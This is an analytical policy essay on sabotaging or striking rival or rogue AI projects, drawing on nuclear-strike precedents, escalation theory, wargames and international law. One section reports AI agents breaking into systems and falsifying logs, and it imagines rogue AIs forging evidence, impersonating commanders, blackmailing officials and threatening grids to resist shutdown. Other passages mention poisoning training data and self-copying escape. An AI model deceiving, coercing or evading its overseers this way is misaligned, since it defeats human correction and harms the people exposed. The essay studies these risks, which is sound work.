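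Syria did not retaliate or rebuild after Israel bombed its reactor. Israel said nothing in public for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Assad to do nothing. Syria denied that it had ever had a reactor and cleared away the ruins. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the Islamic State later captured the area, so the raid may have prevented the group from seizing a reactor, which would have been much worse than Syria getting a bomb.

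A strike on a commercial data center would be hard to keep quiet because millions of customers would notice the outage. But if the target were a secret government AI project, both sides might prefer to say nothing, and the victim could treat the damage as an accident. The chance of keeping an attack secret is an argument for sabotage over bombing. It also means that the public record probably leaves out some successful attacks.

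### Iran since June 2025

INSS observes that Israel's enemies learned from the first two raids. Iran spread its nuclear program over several sites and put the Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain. Around 2010, Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz, but Iran replaced them fairly quickly.

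Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program on June 13, 2025, and the United States then bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. American intelligence agencies thought before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterward they thought it would need about nine months to a year, a delay of about six months, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*.

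The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, starting a much larger war. President Trump launched it partly to keep Iran from getting a bomb. Two months later, the estimate had not changed. American forces had concentrated on conventional military targets, and some analysts thought few important nuclear targets remained that aircraft could readily and safely destroy.

The delay was short mostly because the strikes did not destroy the uranium that Iran had already enriched. Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, but most of the work is in the early stages. By the standard measure, Iran had already done about 99 percent of the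 work needed to reach that level.

Like this stockpile, model weights can survive the destruction of the facility that produced them. But the comparison understates the difficulty for an attacker. Iran has only one stockpile, which commandos could in theory carry away, and American officials have considered ground raids to do that. Seizing one copy of a model's weights would leave any other copies in place.

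Iran may have lost more time than the estimate suggests. Israel also killed leading nuclear scientists, and the former inspector David Albright argues that the killings have made it less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. The estimate concerns what Iran could do if it tried. Iran has not tested a bomb in the 17 months since the first strikes, but it denies wanting one, so the lack of a test doesn't show how much the bombing achieved.

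The strikes made the program harder to monitor. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, and Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency's director thinks most of the highly enriched uranium is probably still at Isfahan, as Israel National News' *IAEA chief* (2026) reports, but he can't verify this.

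An attacker could easily overlook how much information it will lose by striking. A first strike uses information from years of inspections, spying and commercial records. The victim then expels the inspectors, hunts for the spies and stops announcing what it builds. An attacker deciding a year later whether to strike again will know less than it did the first time. An AI company that now publishes model evaluations and construction plans would probably stop publishing them after an attack.

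Iran has also kept building at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex two kilometers from Natanz, where *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) finds more construction in 2026 than ever before. Workers seem to have moved from digging to building inside, according to OKDiario's *Ni las bombas ni el acuerdo con EEUU lo han frenado*, and the U-shaped tunnel entrances might keep a missile from flying straight in. Israeli intelligence reportedly believes Iran has moved centrifuges there, but the satellite images can't confirm or disprove this. Trump has repeatedly threatened the site, but nobody had struck it when Outlook India's *Trump’s Pickaxe Mountain Threat* appeared in November.

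The bombing has not made Iran more willing to bargain. In July, American intelligence analysts concluded that further strikes were unlikely to soften its position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). In June, the United States and Iran had signed a memorandum on ending the war, but the 60-day period for reaching a final agreement ended in August, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Iran's retaliation included missile and drone attacks on American bases. By September, American intelligence described Iran's leaders as more confident that they could keep fighting for months, according to Ynet's *US intelligence*.

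Iran has not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it promised not to build nuclear weapons. But on November 12 the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, called for a discussion of withdrawal, according to Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

This is a problem for supporters of MAIM, who hope that the threat of sabotage will bring inspectors in. Inspectors were already visiting Iran, and the attacks drove them out. Supporters could reply that a threat differs from an attack, and that Iran is fighting enemies who want its government gone. A milder attack on a less hostile state might do less harm to inspections, but Iran is the most recent large test.

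### How close are these cases to AI?

The precedents differ from an attack on AI in several ways that affect the chance of success:

| Target | Could the attacker see it? | Sites | Could the owner replace it? | Nuclear-armed owner? | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German cables, 1914 | Yes | Five cables close together | Not during the war | No | Mostly private |
| Iraqi telephones, 1991 | Mostly | Many | Slowly | No | State |
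| Serbian television, 1999 | Yes | One headquarters, other transmitters | In hours | No | State |
| Viasat, 2022 | Yes | Tens of thousands of modems | In days to weeks | No for Ukraine, yes for the company's home country | Private |
| China, 1964 (not attacked) | Partly | Several | Yes, in an estimated four or five years | Not yet | State |
| Osirak, 1981 | Yes | One | Not without foreign help | No | State |
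| Syria, 2007 | Yes, once spies had found it | One | Not without foreign help | No | State |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Partly | Several, some underground | Partly | No | State |
| A rival's AI project | Buildings yes, research mostly no | Usually several | Yes, if it can get chips | Probably | Mostly private |
| A rogue AI that has spread | Mostly no | Possibly thousands | Yes, by copying itself | No | Many owners, some unaware |

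The nearest precedents for attacking a rogue AI are the attacks on communications, since a rogue AI has almost nothing in common with a reactor like Osirak. In all of those attacks, the target found another way to send messages. Those targets were also governments that could lose the will to fight or make peace, as Serbia did in 1999 after eleven weeks of bombing, but a rogue AI might do neither.

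A rival's AI project is a closer match for the weapons programs, though it has fewer of the weaknesses that made Iraq and Syria easy targets. It would be most like Osirak very early on, if the rival kept nearly all its computing power and its weights on one campus, but the evidence of danger would also be weakest then. By the time the evidence was strong, the project would probably be more like Iran's, with several sites, some protection and a valuable product the owner could move.

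Foreign suppliers affected the outcome at least as much as the bombs did. France never replaced Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Syria could not have built another reactor alone. China and Iran had their own engineers and factories, so a strike could only interrupt their programs. The AI equivalent of a reactor supplier is the small group of companies that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them, so an embargo could matter as much as a strike.

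Bombing Iran gained little by delaying its program six months, because Iran could try again the next year with the same uranium. But an attacker that was itself in a close AI race might consider the same delay well worth a strike.

The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike may pause a nuclear program while driving it underground and giving the attacker a false sense of security. That false sense of security could be more dangerous with AI, because a government that thought it had stopped its rival might relax its safety work or its spying, and AI research can restart on rented chips without any visible construction.

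No government has bombed a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime to stop it from developing a new technology. None of the states whose weapons programs were bombed had nuclear weapons. The United States came closest to attacking a great power's program when it debated striking China's, and even though China did not yet have a bomb, retaliation and a wider war were major concerns. Ukraine's 2026 strikes on Russian data centers hit a nuclear power, but the two countries had already been at war for years.

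Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that attacks on nuclear programs are relatively rare. The few that happened are an unrepresentative sample, because governments attack when they expect to succeed. Israel bombed Osirak and the Syrian reactor because each was a single building in a weaker country, while the United States did not attack China's program. Someone who counted only the attacks that took place would overestimate how well an attack on China's or America's AI would go.

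Private ownership is the least familiar difference. Iraq's reactor served one government, but a company's data center serves customers in many countries, possibly including the attacker's own. Its owners may care more about profits than about a strategic contest, so governments could press the company's investors, insurers, suppliers and foreign subsidiaries long before considering an attack, options Israel didn't have. But a company can move its work abroad faster than a government can move a reactor. After an attack, the company's own government might also take over the project, guard it with soldiers and disregard the customers' views.

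## How could a strike grow into a wider war?

Predictions about how a strike on a nuclear power's AI project could lead to a wider conflict rest on theory, wargames and a few near misses with nuclear weapons. Strategists often picture such a conflict as an escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile steps from mild to extreme. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues give an example for attacks on AI projects:

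| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, secretly degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, deleting code |
| Kinetic strikes | Physical attacks on data centers or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centers at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

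They expect states to begin near the top of this table, with the mildest steps, and think kinetic strikes will probably be unnecessary.

### Would states climb it in order?

Milder steps, such as sabotage, are cheaper than an air strike and less likely to start a war, so a government has good reason to try them first. Stuxnet wrecked Iranian centrifuges some 15 years before American bombs hit the same plant. In 1979, saboteurs widely believed to be Israeli blew up parts for Iraq's Osirak reactor while the parts were still in France, two years before Israel bombed the reactor itself. But in Syria, Israel seems to have gone straight from spying to bombing.

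A government that is short of time may also skip milder steps. If a rival is two months from superintelligence, covert sabotage that slows its work by 10 percent gains only about a week. A failed cyberattack could prompt the owner to copy the weights and spread out the chips, which would make a later strike harder. A government that expects to bomb the site eventually might therefore prefer to bomb it at the start.

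Covert sabotage also makes a poor warning. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which helps hide cyberattacks. But an owner who blames a bad batch of chips won't realize anyone is threatening it, so it will carry on, and the saboteur may mistake this for defiance.

The two sides may not agree on the order of the steps. A cyberattack on a power plant could cut power to a hospital and kill more people than a missile that hits a remote substation. The attacker might still consider the cyberattack milder because it involved no explosives. The owner might respond with something that isn't on the list, such as a blockade or an export ban. Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, borrows a former American official's image of "wormholes" in deterrence, through which states could pass into a much worse conflict without meaning to.

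In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Either country could probably hit one remote campus. If that didn't stop the project, the attacker would have to give up or start a far larger war.

### Retaliation

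The owner could hit back, most obviously at one of the attacker's own data centers. Russia and Ukraine traded such strikes in 2026, though they were already at war.

The two sides would have to judge what counts as an equal response. Suppose the owner has four campuses, the attacker has twelve, and the attack destroys one. The owner might destroy three in return, because it has lost a quarter of its computing power and wants the attacker to lose a quarter too. The attacker counts campuses instead, and destroys two more so that each side has lost three. The owner now has one campus left, and each government can sincerely believe it only matched what the other did.

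Retaliation in kind would not work against an attacker with few data centers. The owner of the struck data center would have to hit something else the attacker valued, such as a port or a power grid, and the conflict would no longer be only about AI.

After an act of sabotage, the owner might also blame the wrong country or take too long to blame anyone. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven two-hour exercises, run between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China stirred up American anger about AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack quickly enough to be useful. CSIS's *Red Kraken* considers a three-day cyber disruption of American ports, during which leaders would have to work out whether China was sending a signal, preparing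 for war or already attacking. Leaders would face the same question after an unexplained failure at a major data center.

### Damage to nuclear command systems

A strike could also damage something the attacker didn't mean to threaten. Nuclear strategists call the connections between nuclear and non-nuclear forces "entanglement". The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, applies the term to missiles that can carry either nuclear or non-nuclear warheads, nuclear and non-nuclear forces that share bases or support, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear command systems.

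Command systems are the main concern of Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*. Many of the satellites, radars and communications links that would carry a nuclear warning or order also serve conventional forces, so an enemy has reason to attack them in a conventional war. *Escalation through Entanglement* describes three ways this could lead to nuclear war:

- In crisis instability, a country fears that it is about to lose its nuclear weapons, or its ability to launch them, and uses them first.
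- In a misinterpreted warning, a country mistakes a conventional attack on its command systems for preparation for a nuclear one.
- The "damage-limitation window" concerns a country that plans to survive a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles on the ground or shooting them down. If it is losing the sensors it needs for this, it may think it has to act before the rest are gone.

Spying can cause the same trouble, because an intruder who only wants to read a military network needs much the same access as one who wants to disable it. Acton warns that a country could misread cyber espionage as the start of an attack. Espionage is the mildest step on the AI escalation ladder, so even a government that only spies could cause a nuclear scare.

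A data center could be entangled with nuclear forces because they share a power line or fiber cable, or because its owner also works for the military. The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which also run data centers for AI. The AI itself could also be part of the nuclear command system. According to the Modern War Institute, American nuclear command depends on more than 250 separate systems, and the general in charge told senators in 2025 that AI would help with awareness of threats and speed up human decisions. Rehman finds it unclear how closely the military will connect its other AI-enabled systems to the nuclear ones, and an attacker would know even less about those connections.

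### Strikes that look nuclear

If a government fired nuclear missiles to create an electromagnetic pulse against a rogue AI, they would look like missiles aimed at cities for much of their flight. Nuclear powers also have reason to expect a nuclear attack on them to start with a pulse, since it could disable their radars and communications.

In January 1995, a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights alarmed Russian radar operators, who thought it might be an American missile from a submarine. One fear was that it would explode high up and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was already active when the rocket fell harmlessly into the sea. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crew. The dozens of explosions needed to cover a large country would cause much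 more alarm, and the attacker would have little time to convince every nuclear power that the target was an AI.

A country that loses its early-warning satellites can no longer see whether missiles are coming. Most American ones orbit about 36,000 kilometers up, far above any planned orbital data center, so debris from a strike on AI satellites would not reach them. But the United States is adding missile-tracking satellites in low orbit, where debris could hit them. Jamming or hacking could also spread from an AI constellation to military satellites that use the same ground stations.

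### Closing windows and short deadlines

A government might strike because it thinks it will soon be too late to stop a rival's AI project. The strike then puts the project's owner under time pressure too, because the attacker will want to hit the project again before it recovers. The owner might respond by attacking the bases from which the next raid would come, and the attacker, foreseeing this, could launch that raid sooner. The owner might also rush to finish its AI on its remaining chips and skip safety tests, so a strike meant to prevent a loss of control could make one more likely.

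Secure nuclear weapons reduce the pressure to act quickly, because a country that can retaliate from submarines whatever happens can wait a day to find out what hit it. If leaders on either side of a strike share Delaney's doubt that even a superintelligence could easily neutralize a nuclear arsenal, they have less reason to hurry.

The leaders of the country that owns the data center may have to decide quickly how to respond if missiles are in the air. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and detection and verification use up much of that time. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, called it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. By the same reasoning, a dozen missiles aimed at one data center would look too few for a nuclear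 first strike, unless the owner suspected that they were meant to kill its leaders or cut its communications.

AI could make these decisions faster and worse. Rehman warns that it could outpace human judgment unless governments build in deliberate delays and ways for people to override it. In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. Rehman cites a similar complaint that older promises to keep humans "in the loop" often leave unclear whether people must also assess the warning data. Requiring a president's approval is a weak safeguard if the president has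 only five minutes to judge an AI's mistaken assessment.

### When the AI takes part

A rogue AI might not wait for governments to settle its fate. It could deceive them, threaten them or offer them a deal.

Nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face break-in and tried to conceal it by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. If agents like these entered a military network during a crisis, the victim might well blame a foreign government. A far more capable AI could cause such a mistake on purpose. Rehman imagines one that inserts fake images into a satellite feed or impersonates people in the nuclear chain of command. If the AI expected a foreign strike on its data center, it could forge evidence that the attacker was planning a nuclear war,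 so that the host government would defend the AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an escaped AI might use private messages and camera feeds to blackmail its opponents. It could also threaten to attack a power grid if anyone tried to shut it down. Officials would have little time to find out whether the threat was a bluff.

A deal would be hard for either side to keep. A new AI has no record of keeping promises, and one copy might not honor what another copy agreed to. People couldn't easily make a credible promise to leave the AI alone, because they would have a strong reason to delete it once they could. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the agents never communicated, so players could not bargain with them.

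An AI that still depended on human power stations and chip factories would have good reason to avoid a nuclear war, but it would have less to lose from one if it could maintain its own machines.

Sabotage meant to disable a model could instead make it unsafe, and might help to create a rogue AI. Rehman warns that poisoned data and false signals could damage a superintelligence's safeguards. He is writing about AI in nuclear command systems, but Hendrycks and colleagues list poisoning data and corrupting model weights among the ways to disrupt a rival's project.

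### One strike, step by step

Blue and Red are two hypothetical nuclear powers. Blue trains its best models on a single desert campus, 200 kilometers from the nearest city. Red is a few months behind. Its spies report that AI now does nearly all the research at the campus.

Red starts with covert sabotage, meant both to delay Blue and to warn it. Chips fail more often and a training run goes wrong. Blue's engineers blame the supplier, and its leaders never hear about the problem. When Blue orders new chips and carries on, Red concludes that Blue is determined to finish its AI.

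Blue eventually finds Red's malware at the campus. The malware has also spread by accident to a missile base that uses the same network software, and Blue finds it there too. Blue could ask Red about it, remove it quietly or prepare for an attack. As a precaution, Blue moves some mobile missiles out of their garrisons. Red's satellites see the missiles move, and its analysts can't agree whether Blue is protecting them or getting ready to fire.

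Red now demands that Blue pause the research and admit inspectors within ten days. Blue knows Red is close behind, so it sees the demand as an attempt to steal its lead. It offers a two-day tour instead. Because it expects an attack, it also copies the weights to another city. Red learns of the copying and decides the tour is a trick.

Red could still extend the deadline, but it launches twelve conventional cruise missiles at night, when few people are on the campus, and telephones Blue's president while they are in flight. Blue's radars pick up some of them. Red has a nuclear version of the same missile, and the missile base is 100 kilometers from the campus, so Blue can't be sure of the warheads or the target. Red's caller is telling the truth, but Red would give the same assurance if it wanted Blue to hold its fire during a nuclear attack.

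Blue waits, and the missiles destroy the campus and kill 40 people. They also cut a fiber cable, and Blue loses its main link to the missile base for twenty minutes. Blue fears that a larger attack has begun and raises its nuclear alert. Red doesn't know about the cable, so it thinks Blue is preparing its nuclear forces over the loss of one data center, and it raises its own alert.

If both sides get through the night, Blue may still retaliate. It fears that doing nothing would invite another strike, so it destroys one of Red's data centers. Red's data centers are in cities, and the attack kills 300 people in nearby apartments. Blue considers the response proportionate because each side has lost one data center, but Red compares its 300 dead with Blue's 40. Meanwhile, Blue has restarted the research from the copied weights, using rented chips and fewer safety checks, and Red no longer knows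 where the work is being done.

Neither side wants a nuclear war, and either could have stopped at several points. But if the two governments face eight such choices and pick the safer option 90 percent of the time, they have a 43 percent chance of picking it all eight times. One bad choice may not lead to war, but it usually leaves worse options for the next choice.

If Blue had instead lost control of the AI, both countries would want it shut down. Red could show Blue the evidence and let Blue cut the power. But Blue might suspect a trick to make it give up its lead, especially if the AI had falsified the campus logs that Blue's engineers checked.

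### What wargames have found

RAND has built a game called Breakwater about this kind of crisis. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists the game's questions: when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND describes its findings from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so the game can't yet show how likely an attack is.

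In an earlier RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), officials and analysts had to recommend an American response to the development of AGI. Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they give people a chance to object, so bypassing them would have left the players most inclined to act with the fewest checks on their judgment.

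Wargames about Taiwan offer a more distant comparison. In a series that The Republic of Agora (2024) describes, three games ended in a nuclear holocaust. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was failing and defeat threatened Communist Party rule. American diplomacy that let China save face did more to prevent nuclear use than nuclear threats did. If Chinese leaders came to believe that their rule depended on AI, destroying their main AI project could put them in a similar position. A strike would then need to come with an offer they could accept, such as a pause that also bound the attacker.

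Some researchers now use AI models as players, which makes it much cheaper to repeat a game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. It argues that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. War on the Rocks cautions that the models' answers depend on how researchers phrase the prompts, and that their stated reasons can be false. Human players have quirks too, and nobody playing a game has to live with the consequences of their decisions.

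### Is the threat or the race to blame?

Critics think MAIM's threats of sabotage would make war more likely. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that each side would be close to paranoid about the other, since nobody can tell exactly when a rival's AI becomes dangerous. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the danger to the AI race instead.

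Some of the evidence supports Hendrycks and Khoja. In Root's simplest model, the United States and China sabotage each other without a doctrine that requires it. In the Two Moonshots exercise, players' beliefs about AGI made them more aggressive.

Mazarr thinks neither government currently expects a sudden, decisive defeat in the AI contest. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model. If he is right, a public American threat to sabotage Chinese AI could persuade Beijing that the contest is more desperate than it had thought.

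Hendrycks and Khoja have the better argument about the underlying cause. Slowing the race would remove most of the reason to attack, whereas withdrawing the threat would leave each side with the same missiles and much the same fears. Their critics can accept this and still object to a policy of promising to attack even when the evidence is unclear.

### Making escalation less likely

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the threat of sabotage but make it safer. They would put large data centers in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger cities. This would save lives in a strike, but it could also make leaders more willing to order one. Remote data centers could also end up near missile silos. Wyoming, for instance, has both nuclear missiles and large data centers.

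Hendrycks and colleagues also want rivals to agree on the steps of the escalation ladder, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. Such an agreement would have helped Blue and Red. It would be awkward to negotiate, though, because each government would in effect be telling the other which attacks it expected to tolerate. The same paper wants states to develop more ways to sabotage AI by cyberattack, so that they don't have to resort to missiles. That could put more foreign malware in networks that also serve the military, which is one of the dangers Acton describes.

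More transparency would help governments avoid attacking harmless data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. An AI system might eventually inspect a site's code and report only whether the site was building a dangerous new model. They call this idea speculative, and both countries would have to trust the system.

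The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026). *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes these as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. They include no verification or enforcement and don't restrain either country's AI.

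The two governments would also have to agree on what to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a report would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first need rules that made their own companies report such incidents. The channel seems most useful for accidents and rogue AIs, where the two countries want the same thing. After a deliberate strike, the victim might not answer the call or believe the caller. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

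Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with mutual restraint. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would back the promise with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and a large effort to make society more resilient. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. His plan relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country total dominance. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before casts some doubt on that assumption, though doubling the pace is still far from a sudden leap. The two countries would also still be racing if both kept investing to avoid falling behind.

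David Frelinger and Mazarr's RAND colleague Karl Mueller rely even more on resilience. In Cold War planning, to "ride out" an attack meant to absorb it and still be able to respond. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. A country that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack the rival's data centers, and the rival would gain less from attacking that country's data centers.

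The two camps disagree most directly about whether data centers should be easy to destroy. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree not to fortify them. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. Mazarr wants to hide, disperse, harden and defend AI infrastructure. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when nuclear peace came from each side knowing that a first strike would not prevent retaliation. In his view, a regime that depends on striking first makes war more likely.

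Mazarr's history is persuasive for a contest between two governments that control their AI. If neither can gain much by striking first, neither has to hurry. But dispersed data centers with plenty of backup power would also give a rogue AI more places to run and make it harder to shut down. The rest of his resilience program doesn't have this drawback. A hospital that can work without the internet, for example, is better prepared for both a foreign cyberattack and an emergency shutdown. A government worried about both a foreign attack and a rogue AI might therefore protect hospitals and power grids first, though its data centers would remain tempting targets.

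## Would a strike be lawful, and who could authorize it?

Two bodies of international law apply to a strike on another country's data center. One governs when a state may use force. The other, the law of armed conflict, governs what each side may attack during the fighting, and it binds the aggressor and the victim equally. A strike could therefore comply with either body of law and still violate the other.

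### The right to use force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other. The accepted exceptions are self-defense, force that the Security Council authorizes, and force used at the host government's invitation.

The ban on threats complicates MAIM, whose supporters want governments to signal in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised that a threat to use force is illegal if the force itself would be. A government therefore can't lawfully threaten to bomb a rival's data center unless the bombing would be lawful.

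Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." Read literally, this means a state must wait for the attack. Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may act slightly earlier, and they usually cite an incident from 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the Caroline, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation."

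A project that is a year from superintelligence falls far short of meeting Webster's test, because nobody has decided to attack anyone and there is time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, but the law requires an attack to be imminent, and a rival that will soon be able to attack may never do so. If the ability to attack were enough, India and Pakistan could each lawfully bomb the other's missile factories.

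Some governments define imminence more loosely. In 2017 Britain's attorney general endorsed a list of factors that includes how likely the attack is, how much damage it would do, and whether there will be another chance to stop it. This looser definition probably offers the best legal argument for striking an AI project, because a government might have no later chance to stop a superintelligence. But the list was written for terrorist plots, in which somebody is already planning an attack.

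Israel made a similar argument about Osirak in 1981. It said it had to bomb the reactor before Iraq started it up, because bombing it later would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. In the same resolution, the Council affirmed Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program, called the raid a serious threat to the international inspection system and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions.

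The strike on Osirak was arguably easier to defend than a strike on a data center would be. Iraq considered itself at war with Israel, and a reactor has far fewer uses than a data center. But governments have since become more tolerant of such strikes, or at least quieter about them. The Security Council did not condemn Israel's 2007 strike on Syria. When the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, it told the Council that it was acting in collective self-defense with Israel. Many international lawyers rejected this claim, but the United States could have vetoed any resolution rejecting it.

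The UN Security Council can authorize force against any threat to the peace, even if nobody has attacked yet. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general advised governments with good evidence of a threat that wasn't imminent to take it to the Council instead of acting alone. The Council could authorize a strike on a smaller state's AI project, or on a rogue AI that all five permanent members feared, but not on an American or Chinese project, because both countries have a veto.

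Sabotage is easier to defend legally than bombing, but it usually isn't lawful either. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks from less serious uses of force. A cyberattack that ruined a week of training would probably be too minor to count as an armed attack, so the victim could respond with sanctions but not military force. The cyberattack would still be unlawful interference in another country's affairs, and if it destroyed the chips, it might also count as a use of force.

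### Is seeking superintelligence an act of war?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war. The Charter doesn't use that older term. The legal test under the Charter is whether a state has used force or carried out an armed attack, and training a model is neither. In the Nicaragua case, the court also held that the only limits on a state's level of armament are those the state has accepted. The Soviet Union's secret work on its first atomic bomb gave the United States no right to bomb the laboratory.

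If a government openly said it would use superintelligence to subjugate its rivals, they would have a stronger claim to self-defense. The statement would be an illegal threat of force, though still not an armed attack. If the government began disabling a rival's nuclear weapons, the rival would clearly have a right to defend itself, but it might no longer be able to.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt, as they did to mutual assured destruction. Customary law does change when enough states act differently and claim a right to do so. But mutual assured destruction shows only that people got used to a dangerous situation, since it never gave any state a legal right to bomb a country for building nuclear weapons.

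A new rule that allowed attacks over plans for an intelligence recursion would also apply to everyone. Most frontier AI companies say they plan to automate AI research, and most of the leading ones are American, so China and Russia could cite the companies' own statements as grounds for bombing data centers in Texas.

### A rogue AI on someone else's soil

If a government that has lost control of an AI invites other states to help, their right to use force is not in question. The case is harder if the government refuses to act or can't. Under the disputed "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state may use force against an armed group in another country if the government there won't or can't stop it. The United States relied on this doctrine when it attacked the Islamic State in Syria in 2014. Critics, including Mexico and Brazil, object that it lets strong states decide when weak ones have failed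 to stop a threat.

The "unwilling or unable" doctrine fits a rogue AI better than a rival's project, because the host state may want the AI gone but lack the means to remove it. The doctrine still requires an attack that has happened or is imminent. An AI that crashed a power grid and killed people might qualify, though no court has ruled on whether something that no human directs can commit an armed attack. A strike would do the most good while the AI was only copying itself quietly from server to server, but at that stage it would not have attacked anyone.

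A state might also plead necessity, which sometimes excuses breaking a rule of international law when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. In March 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground in international waters off Cornwall and began leaking oil. After salvage failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No government protested, and the UN's International Law Commission later cited the bombing as an example of necessity.

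The Torrey Canyon resembles a rogue AI in that nobody was defending it and the damage was spreading. But the owners had abandoned the ship, and it lay outside any country's territory. The Commission also says that necessity can't excuse breaches of the most basic rules, which are generally thought to include the ban on aggression. A plea of necessity might cover destroying an abandoned satellite, but it is much less likely to cover bombing a data center in a country that objects.

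### When is a data center a military objective?

Once one state bombs another, the two are normally in an armed conflict, and the attacker may aim only at military objectives. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that an object qualifies only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An attacker has to apply this test to each target separately, so it can't declare a country's whole AI industry or power network a military objective. If a campus has several buildings, only those in military use can qualify. A building becomes civilian again when its military use ends.

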